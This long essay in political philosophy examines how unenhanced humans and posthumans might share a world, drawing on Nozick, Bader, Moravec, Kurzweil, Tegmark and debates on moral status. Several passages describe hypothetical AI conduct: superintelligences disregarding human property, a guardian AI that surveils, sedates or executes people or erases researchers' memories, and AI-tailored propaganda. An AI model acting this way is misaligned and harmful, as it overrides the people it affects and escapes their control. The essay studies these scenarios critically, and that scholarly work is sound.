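# Coexistence of unenhanced humans and posthumans under a protective order

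## What would it mean for unenhanced people and posthumans to share a protected world?

Coexistence between unenhanced humans and posthumans is a problem in political philosophy and in the study of the long-term future. It would arise if technology let some people change their intelligence, lifespan or bodies far beyond the present human range while others preferred to stay as they are. Writers have proposed several arrangements under which both groups could live as they wish, most of which depend on an institution strong enough to stop one group from overrunning the other.

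### A valley and a city

Suppose that 40,000 people live in a farming valley and refuse enhancement. (All figures here are illustrative.) They take ordinary medicine and die at about ninety. They are *baseline humans*, people without any enhancement beyond the present human range of abilities and lifespan. A city upriver is home to ten million *digital minds*, which run on computer hardware. Some of them grew up in the valley, copied their brains into software and have since developed abilities far beyond any human's. They are also *posthumans*, beings that began as humans or descend from them, and whose abilities far exceed the human range. Engineers built the city's other minds from scratch.

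If the city's minds think a thousand times faster than the farmers and the valley's council meets once a month, the city has about 83 years of thinking time between meetings. A factor of a thousand may be modest. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) calculated that a tenth of a second would feel like four months to a small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second. Speed is one part of the *power gap* between the groups, along with wealth, numbers and the ability to use force.

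The posthumans in the city have uses for the valley's land and water, and could quickly take both from the unenhanced farmers who live there. A *protective order* stops them. It consists of the institutions that prevent any group from seizing, coercing or destroying another, so it also forbids the farmers to blow up the city's power lines. The order reserves some territory, resources and legal powers for unenhanced people, called their *protected domain*. A state, the parties to a treaty, or a *guardian* (a superintelligent AI given the task) might enforce the order.

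A farmer's twenty-year-old daughter may also want to move to the city and become posthuman. If the order keeps the city out of the valley but stops her from leaving, it protects her neighbors' choice to remain unenhanced but not her choice to change.

### Why the question arises

Anyone who builds a guardian has to decide what it should do about enhancement. It could forbid enhancement and keep humanity in its present form. Unenhanced people would then be safe, but people who wanted to become posthuman would have no way to do so. Tegmark describes a less strict guardian, the Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one with as little interference as possible. It would discourage researchers who tried, then distract them, and if necessary erase their memories of their progress. The Gatekeeper tolerates cyborgs, people with machine parts, so it limits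 transformation without forbidding it.

If a guardian let transformation run freely, or if nobody built a guardian, the valley would survive only as long as the city's minds tolerated it. The roboticist Hans Moravec was fairly relaxed about this prospect. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of the 1998 book *Robot*, he called intelligent machines humanity's progeny and advised people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

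Yet Moravec also made the practical case for protecting both choices. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he argued that if governments outlawed transformation, some people would pursue it in secret, with ugly confrontations when the authorities found them. He also argued that if governments set no limits, transformed humans of arbitrary power might trample the planet, on purpose or by accident. The moral case is that the farmer who stays and the daughter who leaves do no wrong merely by choosing as they do, so a policy that overrides either of them needs a justification.

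### Four designs

Separate territories are the most obvious way to protect both groups. Digital minds and enhanced people may not enter the valley, and its residents may not sell land to outsiders. This preserves the farmers' whole way of life, because they don't have to compete with the city for work or for their children's attention. But a border does little to protect the valley if the city's digital minds dam or heat its river upstream.

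A guaranteed share of resources protects people wherever they live. In the early 1980s James Albus, then head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries, so that total automation would make everyone a capitalist. The resource bargain that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed for humans and digital minds is similar. With a large enough share, the farmers could live well in the middle of the city, but they might still lose their neighbours, their dialect and the view from the hill, which income does not replace.

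The design that gives Earth to baseline humans and space to everyone else separates them by distance instead of a border. The river problem disappears, since no posthuman industry operates on Earth, and posthumans get nearly all the matter and energy there is. But posthumans who would rather have stayed on Earth lose out.

In the remaining design, people may move between many jurisdictions. The valley and the city are two communities among thousands, and a common authority guarantees that anyone may leave. The philosophical model is Robert Nozick's framework, a set of common rules for communities with different ideals. Individual choice counts for more than the survival of any one community. If all the young people leave the valley, nobody has broken a rule, but the old people who remain may feel that the order has protected nothing they cared about.

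### The scenarios of the 1990s

Moravec's 1993 essay combines the planetary reserve with the guaranteed income. He expected robots to replace almost all human labour by the middle of the twenty-first century. Voters would tax the robot companies, pay themselves pensions and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Robots would have no vote. Lawmakers would build the law into the companies' motives, require law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws, and force companies that grew too large to split up.

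People on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and longevity within broad human bounds. To go further, a person would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, the emigrant would receive a severance payment, enough for a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec used the name "Exes" both for such emigrants and for companies whose parent firms on Earth had failed. Voters might let one copy of the emigrant stay on Earth, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

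Moravec thought that the space frontier would develop faster than Earth's tame economy, so people who left late might routinely be eaten, their materials and useful thoughts reorganised to serve another being's goals. The freedom to transform therefore loses value the longer people wait to use it. Faster growth in space also threatens those who stay. Ex-humans live under no mandatory law and ex-companies can rewrite the laws built into them, while Earth's defence rests on companies that operate under tighter restrictions. Moravec expected most Exes to behave decently because a good reputation is valuable among immortals. That gives Exes a reason to deal honestly with one another, but much less clearly a reason to spare people on Earth, who would have little to offer them.

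Moravec did not promise that machines would support humans permanently. In the synopsis of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences support humanity "for a while", and the future belongs to "wild" ones. In the 1993 account, even tame companies would learn to steer their customers with subtle cues, much as adults redirect toddlers. *Robots*, a 1999 review in The Futurist, highlighted Moravec's thought that humans might end up as animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

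The inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing at the end of the same decade, put more trust in respect as a safeguard. In his picture of 2099, software-based people vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, and a "grandfather" law requires them to protect unenhanced humans out of reverence for their own origins. Despite this protection, people without implants have dwindled until they are hard to find, and they can no longer hold a meaningful conversation with people who have implants.

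### Tegmark's zones and sectors

Tegmark's book describes twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence and gives reasons to doubt each of the attractive ones. In the "libertarian utopia", Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, and the only rule everywhere is that private property is protected. Groups of people created the human-only zones by agreeing early on to forbid land sales to non-humans there. Residents of these zones live much as people do now, but with less poverty and better medicine. In the mixed zones, most landowners have sold a little land to AIs in exchange for a permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants.

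Tegmark doubted that this world would come about. Most AI researchers expected engineers to build superhuman machines from scratch before anyone could upload a brain, in which case there might never be any posthumans. Tegmark also doubted that it would last. The superintelligences might merge, or the smartest might take over, and since they would need nothing from humans, it is hard to see why they would respect human property rights. Kurzweil had suggested that AIs would respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replied that people owe their existence to their DNA but still use birth control to avoid passing it on. This is a good reply to anyone who expects gratitude to arise by itself, but it leaves open whether designers could deliberately build respect for human property into the machines.

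A more troubling possibility for the valley is that the AIs could honour every deed and still get the land by persuasion, through a political campaign to permit sales or an offer to a parent whose child is ill. Birth rates could also fall without outside interference, which Tegmark thought might drive humans extinct in just a few millennia. Nor does a pure property regime protect people from cruelty within a zone. In Tegmark's example, a vindictive psychopath legally tortures an uploaded copy of an enemy.

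In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, people are protected by a single superintelligence rather than by property rights. It divides Earth into sectors to suit different tastes: religious sectors, a sector for pleasure, another for learning, and a traditional one where people live off the land without fear of famine. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add more rules. A person who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. All children learn that other sectors exist and that they may move there.

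This arrangement removes most of the suffering that the property regime permits, along with self-government. Everyone wears a device that lets the AI watch, sedate or execute them. Some groups resent the limits on having children, others are outraged by what goes on in neighbouring sectors, and people who want more say over their society keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Tegmark also worried that life might lack meaning. People drift towards the sectors that supply any experience they ask for, and find that nothing they do is a real challenge, because the AI has already made every discovery worth making.

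The sectors are also difficult to use as a model here because they sort humans by taste. A sector for posthumans would run into the universal ban on rival superintelligence, which limits how far its residents could grow. The daughter could leave the valley for such a sector, but she would face the same limit.

### Recent pluralist proposals

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend the many-jurisdictions design without a dictator. They imagine humans and AIs spread over many planets, with markets, democratic government and layers of federation, with larger layers demanding less of their members. They respond to the fear that whoever reaches space first will own it forever by arguing that trade moves resources to the users who value them most, regardless of who held them at the start. For example, Rockefeller's and Carnegie's companies began with enormous advantages, but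 neither dominates its world market today.

This is reassuring about oligarchs but rather alarming for the valley, where the farmers are the original owners and the highest bidder lives upriver. Goldstein and Salib would let democracies tax the rich and pay the poor, which addresses poverty but does not keep anyone's land in the family. To preserve the valley, a liberal order would need limits on land sales or an ongoing subsidy, either of which would reduce efficiency somewhat.

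The philosopher William MacAskill states the pluralist aim more cautiously in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares society to travellers lost in the wilderness, who do not know their destination but do know they should get to higher ground. MacAskill rejects pursuing a fixed ideal, because past utopias look appalling to later generations, and solving problems one at a time, because superintelligence will bring too many at once. His suggested conditions include very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of futures still open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

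MacAskill leaves the concrete institutions to later essays, but his proposal clearly bears on the valley. Nobody yet knows whether radical enhancement is a good idea. A world that contains both the valley and the city can recover from a mistake about it more easily than a world that has banned enhancement or made it universal. The farmers want permanent protection, however, and this reasoning protects the valley only as a kind of insurance, which people drop once the risk has passed. Goldstein and Salib also object that viatopia sounds liberal in the abstract but risks illiberalism in practice.

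### Fairness, acceptance and durability

Any protective order can be judged by whether it is fair, whether people would accept it, and whether it would last. Fairness depends on what each side receives and gives up. Moravec's emigrants give up all their legal rights in order to grow, and they could reasonably object to that even if everyone on Earth were content. Acceptance depends on actual people and minds, who may reject a fair division because the city's minds regard farmland as waste, or because the farmers cannot bear what happens in the city. Durability depends on the power gap. The city's minds might sign an agreement while they still need the farmers' consent, and the agreement has to hold after they no longer need it. A design can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, Tegmark's dictator might keep the peace for a very long time under terms that its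 subjects never had the chance to refuse.

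## How does Nozick's framework let incompatible ways of life coexist?

The idea of many jurisdictions that anyone may leave owes most to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last part, Nozick answers the objection that such a state sounds dull by arguing that it would let people with incompatible ideals each try to live by them. He meant this argument to stand without the theory of rights in the earlier chapters, so rejecting his libertarianism is not enough to refute it.

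Nozick started from the problem that utopia should be the best world for everyone in it, but people disagree about which world is best. He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and several dozen others, and challenged readers to describe one society that would suit them all. The farmers in the valley and the digital minds in the city upriver differ even more than Buddha and Sinatra did.

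### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick's model is a thought experiment in which a person can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. Every rational inhabitant may then stay or, like the world's creator, imagine a new world and move there, and the inhabitants of that world may do the same. Many worlds will empty as soon as they appear. A world is stable if everyone stays because nobody can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last.

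Nozick used "association" for a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave, and "east-berlin" for a world that does not let some of them leave. "Rational" here is a placeholder for whatever properties give humans their full rights, so digital minds count as rational if they have those properties.

Under these rules, if a man imagines a world in which he is absolute monarch, his subjects can imagine the same world without him and move there. More generally, an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. Economists use a closely related idea, the core of an economy, which is the set of allocations that no coalition could improve on for all its members by trading what they own among themselves.

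If the posthumans in a shared world treat the 40,000 farmers so badly that they would do better alone, the farmers leave together for a new world. This protects the weak without relying on anyone's kindness. But it works because creating a new world takes no resources, whereas a real coalition that left would have only its own assets to live on.

Nozick did not prove that any stable worlds exist, and he gave a case in which none do. Suppose a community of *n* members produces a total well-being of *n*² and divides it equally. Each member gets *n*²/*n* = *n*, so a community of 101 is better for everyone than a community of 100, and people keep leaving for larger ones. A city whose digital minds all benefit from one another's discoveries might come close to this case.

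### Wants made to order

Someone could cheat by imagining a world full of slaves who want nothing more than to be his slaves. They would never leave, so the world would be stable. Nozick therefore forbade any description from which it follows logically that the inhabitants most want to live in that world, or to obey a certain kind of person. An imaginer might get around this by not mentioning the slaves' wants and instead giving them a childhood that, according to his theory of conditioning, produces those wants. So the rule also excludes descriptions that the imaginer knows will cause such wants. Nozick reasoned that it need not cover effects the imaginer doesn't know about, because he can't exploit them.

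For a society of humans, this rule only fixes a technical problem in a thought experiment, since nobody can create people with chosen wants. The city's engineers can, and they could build minds that long to work for nothing and would never use their freedom to leave. A framework that includes digital minds would need Nozick's rule as an actual law, which would be hard to draft because whoever builds a mind has to give it some wants. Nozick's exemption for ignorance would also cover fewer cases as designers learn to predict how an upbringing turns out. Posthumans with that skill could use it on baseline humans too, which would make the farmers' consent worth very little.

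### What a member is worth to the others

The model's best-known result is that a newcomer can't take more from an association than she contributes, measured by what the other members value. This is because they admit her only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get her.

A person doesn't have to accept much less from an association than her marginal contribution, which is the difference her presence makes to the other members. If one association offers her less, another that values her equally can offer slightly more, and the bidding stops when it reaches her marginal contribution. The associations can't collude to keep their offers low, because people can imagine an unlimited number of rivals. Nozick pointed out that firms competing for a worker behave in the same way.

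Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a farmer applies to join a group of digital minds in the city. The group earns 1,000,000 a year without him and would earn 1,000,300 with him, so it will pay him at most 300. Food, heating and a place to sleep cost 2,000, so he cannot live on the offer. In the model he turns it down and imagines a world of people like himself, where a good dairyman is worth 5,000 to his neighbours. Baseline humans who contribute little to posthumans thus end up living with one another, though nobody has expelled them. Most of the farmers would be happy with that, but a baseline human who loves the city would not be. A person too ill to contribute much anywhere would have no good offers.

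Nozick allowed exceptions to this rule. Members may give from their own shares. An association may also adopt a different principle, such as equal division, if everyone in it agrees, since a dissenter would leave for an association without that principle. The valley could share its harvest equally, and a city could support every human who asks to be admitted if all its minds wanted to.

A further qualification, more important for people who live beside posthumans, is that a member can gain far more from an association than the others give up to provide it. Nozick's example is being part of a normal social network. A medical cure is a better example here, because once the city's minds have found it, they can share it using almost no resources, and it may save a farmer's life. Baseline humans could benefit greatly from posthuman neighbours as long as they need things that are easy to copy.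 Land and energy are different, because the city cannot use what the farmers are using.

Nozick also guessed that people would rather live among others whose talents are different from theirs but equally great than stand out among less talented people. "No one will choose to be a queen bee," he wrote. If posthumans feel the same way, they will seek out other posthumans, which is a second reason to expect the two groups to live apart.

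### From worlds to communities

In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. People may enter them if the members agree, leave if they wish, and shape them as they like. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader applies the definition of stability for imagined worlds to these communities. A community is utopian for its members if none of them would rather belong to another community that they think would be stable. The framework becomes a "meta-utopia" if every community in it is utopian in this sense.

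Nozick's framework is liberal, but it permits communities that are not. He accepted that a community might ban books, regulate sex or insist on equal sharing, and that it need not let members opt out of its rules while staying. The valley may therefore forbid enhancement within its borders, and the city may require it. He justified this on the grounds that members of a face-to-face community cannot avoid what offends them, and that such a community can own its land jointly and so decide what happens there. Neither reason applies to a nation. With 40,000 people, the valley is rather large for a face-to-face community, so its ban would be easier to justify if it owned its land jointly. If each family owns its own farm, it is unclear whether the majority may keep a resident's enhanced cousin off the public road. Nozick raised this kind of case, a village with public streets, and admitted that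 he could not resolve it.

Nozick had another argument for the framework, which applies even if one kind of society is best for everybody. People are too complicated for anyone to design that society in advance. It is safer to use a filter: let people set up many communities, let members abandon or repair the bad ones, and keep records so that someone can retry a rejected pattern when conditions change. A way of life does not need to be popular to survive this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later took the Israeli kibbutz as a fair test of how many people would choose socialism when they had a decent alternative, and put the figure at about six per cent of adults. That was enough to keep the kibbutzim going. But the filter could also eliminate the valley.

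Nozick applied the same idea to enhancement. In a footnote, he complained that biologists treat genetic engineering as a design problem, worrying about what sort of person to produce. He suggested a "genetic supermarket" that would fill prospective parents' orders, within certain moral limits, so that no central decision would fix the future human type. He also considered how a government could keep the numbers of boys and girls equal by making clinics pair couples who wanted a boy with couples who wanted a girl. If more couples wanted one sex, some of them would pay others to switch. A protective order could in theory use a similar market to keep up the number of unenhanced births, though parents would then be taking money to have a child with fewer abilities.

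### The cost of moving

Nozick named several ways the real world differs from his model. Nobody can create ideal companions at will, communities impinge on one another, learning about other places and moving to them is difficult, and some communities will keep their members ignorant. Bader focuses on the difficulty of moving and on how communities affect each other, because both can make an association look utopian when it isn't.

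People who stay in a place when moving is free prefer it, but when moving is expensive they may stay because they can't afford to leave. Bader concludes that stability is evidence of a utopian association only where there are no such costs, and that a more than minimal state might be better than a minimal one at reducing them.

For the farmers, the largest barrier to moving to the city is the transformation itself. A person can try a kibbutz for a year and go home, but a woman who has copied her brain into software and expanded her memory a thousandfold may have no way back to the valley. If she reports that life is better in the city, her neighbours cannot tell whether her life improved or her standards changed. Nozick's filter depends on people trying communities and judging them, so it works badly when trying a community changes the person judging it. Public money could help, for instance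 by paying for reversible enhancements or for stays in the city that require no enhancement.

The city's digital minds can join or start communities much more easily. They can move by copying themselves to another computer, found a community by running a simulation, and fill it with companions they build. For them, Nozick's real framework would come close to his imaginary one. Baseline humans would still need land, which is limited.

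People who are driven out of a community also bear the burden of leaving. Nozick conceded that "if you don't like it here, leave" is a weak reply to someone who has spent a lifetime in a community and then sees it change. His remedy was a contract in which the community promises to compensate members if it departs from an agreed structure. A farmer could sign one with a valley community in case it ever votes to admit posthumans. The contract would not help if the community kept to its rules but the city next door became unbearable.

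### Experiments, pollution and land

In the model, one association can affect another only by attracting its members, whereas real neighbours can affect each other in other ways. Bader treats this mainly as a problem of coercion, since the stability of an association that holds its members by force is not evidence of what they want. But the city could ruin the valley without forcing anyone to stay or leave. Nozick gave a central authority the task of preventing invasions and settling disputes between communities "in some reasonable fashion", and did not specify what would count as reasonable.

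Suppose a physics experiment in the city has a one in a thousand chance (also an illustrative figure) of killing everyone in the valley. That is 40 deaths on average, and no farmer has agreed to the risk. The city's minds may keep backup copies elsewhere, in which case they would lose only an afternoon. A principle from Nozick's theory of the state might apply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains it, a protection agency may stop outsiders from using unreliable methods of punishment on its clients merely because the methods are risky, but it must compensate the outsiders for the disadvantage this causes them. By analogy, the order could stop the experiment, and the farmers would owe the city compensation. That is fair enough between human neighbours, but here 40,000 farmers would have to compensate ten million minds that think a thousand times faster, perhaps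 for the loss of a whole branch of physics. Unless the compensation is largely symbolic, the farmers could not afford this protection.

Pollution raises the question of who holds the right in the first place. The digital minds do not drink from the river or breathe the air, and a temperature that suits their machines may kill the valley's fish. If the farmers own a right to a cold river, the city has to buy their permission to warm it, but if the city owns a right to discharge heat, the farmers have to pay it to stop, and they will never have enough money. Human neighbours can sometimes reach much the same outcome by bargaining, whoever holds the right at first, but with a large power gap the initial assignment decides nearly everything. A right to perfectly clean air and water would let any farmer veto most of what the city does, so somebody has to decide how much pollution to allow, and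 the argument from stable worlds does not supply that threshold.

Competition for land can harm farmers even if nobody breaks a rule. If a hectare earns a farmer 3,000 a year and would earn the city 50,000, a farmer who owns it can refuse to sell, but his tenant can't match the city's rent and his younger son can't buy a farm. Land and resources that nobody owns yet are even less secure. Nozick held that taking unowned things can give other people a complaint if it leaves them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as a condition on overall welfare, which the taker can satisfy by paying compensation. On this reading the baseline is low, roughly how well off people would have been if everything had stayed in common. The condition therefore guarantees the farmers a modest standard of living but no territory, and posthumans could claim the seabed, the asteroids and most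 of the sunlight, provided that the farmers remained better off than people in a world without private property.

### People who want everyone to live one way

Nozick sorted utopians by what they want for other people. Existentialists want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, missionaries hope to persuade everybody to join, and imperialists are prepared to force them to. Existentialists can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, though they won't admire its variety. Imperialists will oppose it for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

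Both sides of the river could produce all three of Nozick's kinds of utopian. Some farmers might want only to be left alone, others might write pamphlets against enhancement, and others might bomb the laboratories so that nobody could ever become posthuman. In the city, an imperialist might decide to upload everyone in the valley in their sleep, sincerely believing that she was rescuing them from dying at ninety.

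Bader argues that Nozick's framework forbids only the act of imposing a way of life on others, although it is commonly misread as outlawing the people who want to do so. Farmers who hate enhancement can have a community without it, and uploaders can have one in which everyone is uploaded, but neither group can control the other. Bader's reason is that utopia has to be best for each person, so it can take account only of preferences that could all be satisfied together. One person's wish to live among baseline humans can be satisfied alongside another's wish to live among posthumans, but a wish for there to be no posthumans cannot be satisfied alongside a wish for everyone to be posthuman. The framework therefore satisfies preferences about one's own community and disregards preferences about other people's.

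However, the wish that nobody should become posthuman can rest on two different grounds. A farmer may think that enhancement insults God, which is a preference about how others live. Or he may think that posthumans will sooner or later kill his family. In that case he is asking for protection, which is the framework's purpose, and telling him that the city is none of his business is not an adequate answer. The authority has to decide whether he is right about the danger. It is similarly hard to say whether a couple's wish to grow old near their grandchildren is about their own community or about the grandchildren's lives.

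Bader accepts that imperialists will see the framework as one more ideal that others have forced on them, and that in a sense they are right, since any set of common rules disappoints people who wanted different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether the ban on conquest could rest on ignorance instead of a moral premise. Since nobody knows which communities are best, a sensible utopian will want the experiments to continue. This is quite a strong reply to human zealots. But a posthuman might really know much more than the farmers about what makes lives go well, and the argument would then lose much of its force just when the farmers need it. They would do better to rely on a right to refuse that holds even when refusing is foolish.

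### What the stability test misses

Bader's most damaging objections concern gaps in the argument. Nozick wanted the authority to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but the argument about stable associations doesn't determine who owns what, which is the central question in all the disputes over the river and the land.

The argument also doesn't rule out killing. An association counts as stable if every member who exists at the time would rather stay. If the city's minds killed every farmer who was unhappy in the valley, the remaining farmers would all be content and the valley would count as stable. It would also count as stable if the city altered the unhappy farmers until they liked it there. Nozick's rule against made-to-order wants restricts how people may imagine a world at the outset, but Bader sees nothing in the framework argument that restricts how preferences change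 later.

On Bader's reading, even forced entry into an association can be acceptable, because it doesn't matter how people came to be there as long as they now want to remain. The uploader who takes the valley's residents in their sleep therefore has a defence if they all wake up delighted. The problem is worse if the aim is merely to get as close to utopia as possible. Bader describes an association that would collapse if one member left, so that forcing her to stay gives many people the community they want at her expense. The valley's only doctor might be such a member.

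Bader concludes that the utopian argument is best taken as extra support for a minimal state already justified on other grounds. So under a protective order, the farmers need rights to their lives, their land and the contents of their minds before the framework starts to operate, because they can't derive those rights from it.

### Equal rights and unequal powers

Nozick gave every rational creature the same right to imagine worlds and move to them, while Bader describes the inhabitants as having the same powers of imagination. Equal rights amount to equal powers in the thought experiment, because anyone with the right can create a world just by imagining it. In practice, people can use a right to found a community only as far as their land, labour and weapons allow. The farmers and the city's minds could therefore hold identical rights, but only the city could do much with them.

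The threat to leave also loses its force. Nozick's monarch suffers when his subjects go, because he needs them. If the farmer in the earlier example leaves, the digital minds lose 300 out of 1,000,300, or about 0.03 per cent of their income, and they might benefit from the extra space. In the model, the farmer could still move to a new world that the city could not reach, but in reality he has to go somewhere that the city has agreed not to take.

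Theories of justice often depend on conditions that nobody thought could change. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, gives scarcity, mortality and limited altruism as examples, and argues that imagined technological societies are worth studying because they lead people to ask whether such conditions are permanent. Rough equality of power is another such condition. Nozick referred readers to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances for ways to control the central authority, but the methods described there depend on ordinary citizens being able to understand, outvote and, at worst, overthrow officials.

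### Meta-utopia after superintelligence

People who think about what should follow advanced AI have taken a renewed interest in Nozick's framework, which he called meta-utopia. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, a self-published essay by Max Ramsahoye (2026), treats MacAskill's viatopia as a descendant of Nozick's idea. Ramsahoye asks what would keep a world of many cultures from collapsing into one or breaking up into prisons. In the essay, the answer depends on cultural integrity, which is how well a community passes on its way of life to children and newcomers, and permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Each can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

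| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultural integrity** | Enclosure: each community lasts, but nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: distinct communities with free movement |
| **Weak cultural integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their character and nothing replaces it | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

The valley could end up in any of these boxes. With open borders and weak traditions, it would become a suburb of the city within a generation or two, perhaps helped by propaganda that AI tailored to each farmer's psychology. Ramsahoye expects threatened communities to respond with shields, such as AI systems that screen every incoming message. Enough of these shields would protect the farmers from the city but also trap the daughter. In the extreme case, a community would produce members who never want to leave, deliberately altering preferences in the way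 Bader sees as a problem.

Nozick's framework has rules against invasion but none against persuasion, and Ramsahoye's grid usefully shows how a community could disappear without being invaded. But its single scale for borders is too coarse. The valley might let anyone leave while limiting how heavily the city may advertise, much as a country can allow emigration and still regulate broadcasting. Such restrictions can only go so far, since people can't choose a place they have never heard of.

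Ramsahoye suggests an "Internet Government" as a common institution, a virtual parliament in which AI representatives speak for the various cultures. This would spare the farmers from having to argue with minds a thousand times faster than theirs, but they would still need a way to check that their representative was arguing for what they want.

Ramsahoye also regards permanent variety as a lesser moral catastrophe if it means that nobody ever weeds out the worse communities in favour of the more morally advanced ones. Nozick left this selection to the people who move in and out. Anyone else who does it needs a standard of moral progress. The farmers should be wary of this, because posthumans who apply their own standard may decide that the valley falls short.

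## Would unenhanced people keep equal rights among superior minds?

Given Bader's objections, the farmers need rights to their lives, land and minds that Nozick's framework cannot supply. Whether they would have such rights among posthumans depends on why anyone has rights. If the farmers have rights because of what they are, the city owes them protection and wrongs them by withdrawing it. Otherwise, protection is a favour that the city may end when it finds a better use for the valley.

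### One threshold or two

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and some beings may have more of it than others. Most people think a person has more than a sheep. Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubted that anything could rank above persons as persons rank above sheep. He favoured the view that moral status depends on whether a being can act for reasons and answer for what it does. The farmers and the city's posthumans can both do this, so on this view they have equal status, even if the posthumans do it better. John Rawls had earlier compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some lie nearer the centre.

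Some enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than other persons. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagined "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspected that Buchanan was right that merely increasing a capacity humans already have would not raise moral status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged from the combined improvement of capacities found in animals, so further improvement might produce a new kind of capacity. One example he proposed is the ability to experience another individual's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

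Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, calls beings with a higher moral status than persons post-persons. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement affects status, from a weak one, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A Spanish language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate class. If all human persons are equals in the way those students are, there could still be a higher status above theirs, just as the school could have an advanced class. The equality of present-day people therefore doesn't settle whether posthumans would be their equals.

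Nobody can say what would qualify a being as a post-person, with a higher moral status than persons. Agar thinks this is to be expected, because anyone who fully understood how post-persons reason could reason that way too, and would already be one of them. He recommends deferring to much better reasoners, as a student defers to a mathematician. He thinks these reasoners would probably recognise a higher moral status, because the small range of mental powers observed so far already includes three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons), and the range above has no limit.

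Three levels are a weak basis for extrapolation, especially since one of them is made up of rocks. Deferring to posthumans on this question is also riskier than deferring to experts in mathematics, because posthumans could gain from the answer. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that humans would share the top rank with posthumans while every animal stayed below. Posthumans who concluded that they alone belonged at the top would have the same reason to distrust their conclusion.

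Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, answered that beings with far better moral judgement would be more admirable than humans without having a higher status. He also posed a dilemma for anyone who disagrees. If status simply rises with ability, then any two people who differ in ability also differ in status. If there is instead a second threshold, above the one humans already meet, somebody should be able to say where it lies. Agar would reply that humans can't know. That is consistent, but it gives unenhanced people no way to check a posthuman's claim to have crossed it.

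The threshold view holds that all persons are equal and that persons rank above animals. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that there is no principled way to hold both. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that anyone who ranks persons above animals out of respect for their capacities must also rank radically enhanced persons above other persons. Unenhanced people could say instead that they have their status because they are human. But McMahan notes that many people who accept research on human embryos evidently don't think species membership is enough, and if species did matter, posthumans might belong to a different species and claim a higher status for that reason.

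### A rescue and a killing

Suppose that a ferry overturns in the river and a rescuer can reach only one of two passengers. One is a farmer with 40 years left to live. The other is a posthuman with a biological body, no backup copy and 4,000 years ahead of her. (These figures are illustrative.)

The passengers can have equal status without the rescuer having to toss a coin to choose between them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that we might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because she will benefit more, without thinking that she has a higher status. By the same reasoning, the rescuer should save the posthuman, who stands to lose a hundred times as many years.

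On a graded view of moral status, each of the posthuman's years may also count for more. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish super-patients, which have superhuman moral status, from super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They cite Shelly Kagan's proposal to weight every interest by the status of whoever has it. With a weight of five, the posthuman's claim rises from 100 times the farmer's to 500 times, but the rescuer's choice stays the same.

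The answer changes if the second passenger is a digital mind who made a backup five hours before the accident. If she thinks at a thousand times human speed, she would lose about seven months of experience, while the farmer would lose 40 years. The rescuer should save the farmer unless the digital mind's status makes each of her months worth about 70 of his.

Equal status matters more to the farmer when somebody has a reason to kill him. Suppose the posthuman is dying of a disease that her doctors can cure only by killing the farmer for his tissue. If he is her equal, they must not kill him, however many years she would gain. If her status is higher than his, whether they may kill him depends on how much higher.

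McMahan's figures imply only a small difference. He thinks most people would accept the killing of one innocent person to prevent enough murders, and for the sake of argument he puts that number at roughly 1,000. If the potential victims were supra-persons, 950 or 900 might be enough. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures the doctors must still refuse, and the farmer loses very little security, because almost nobody ever faces such a choice.

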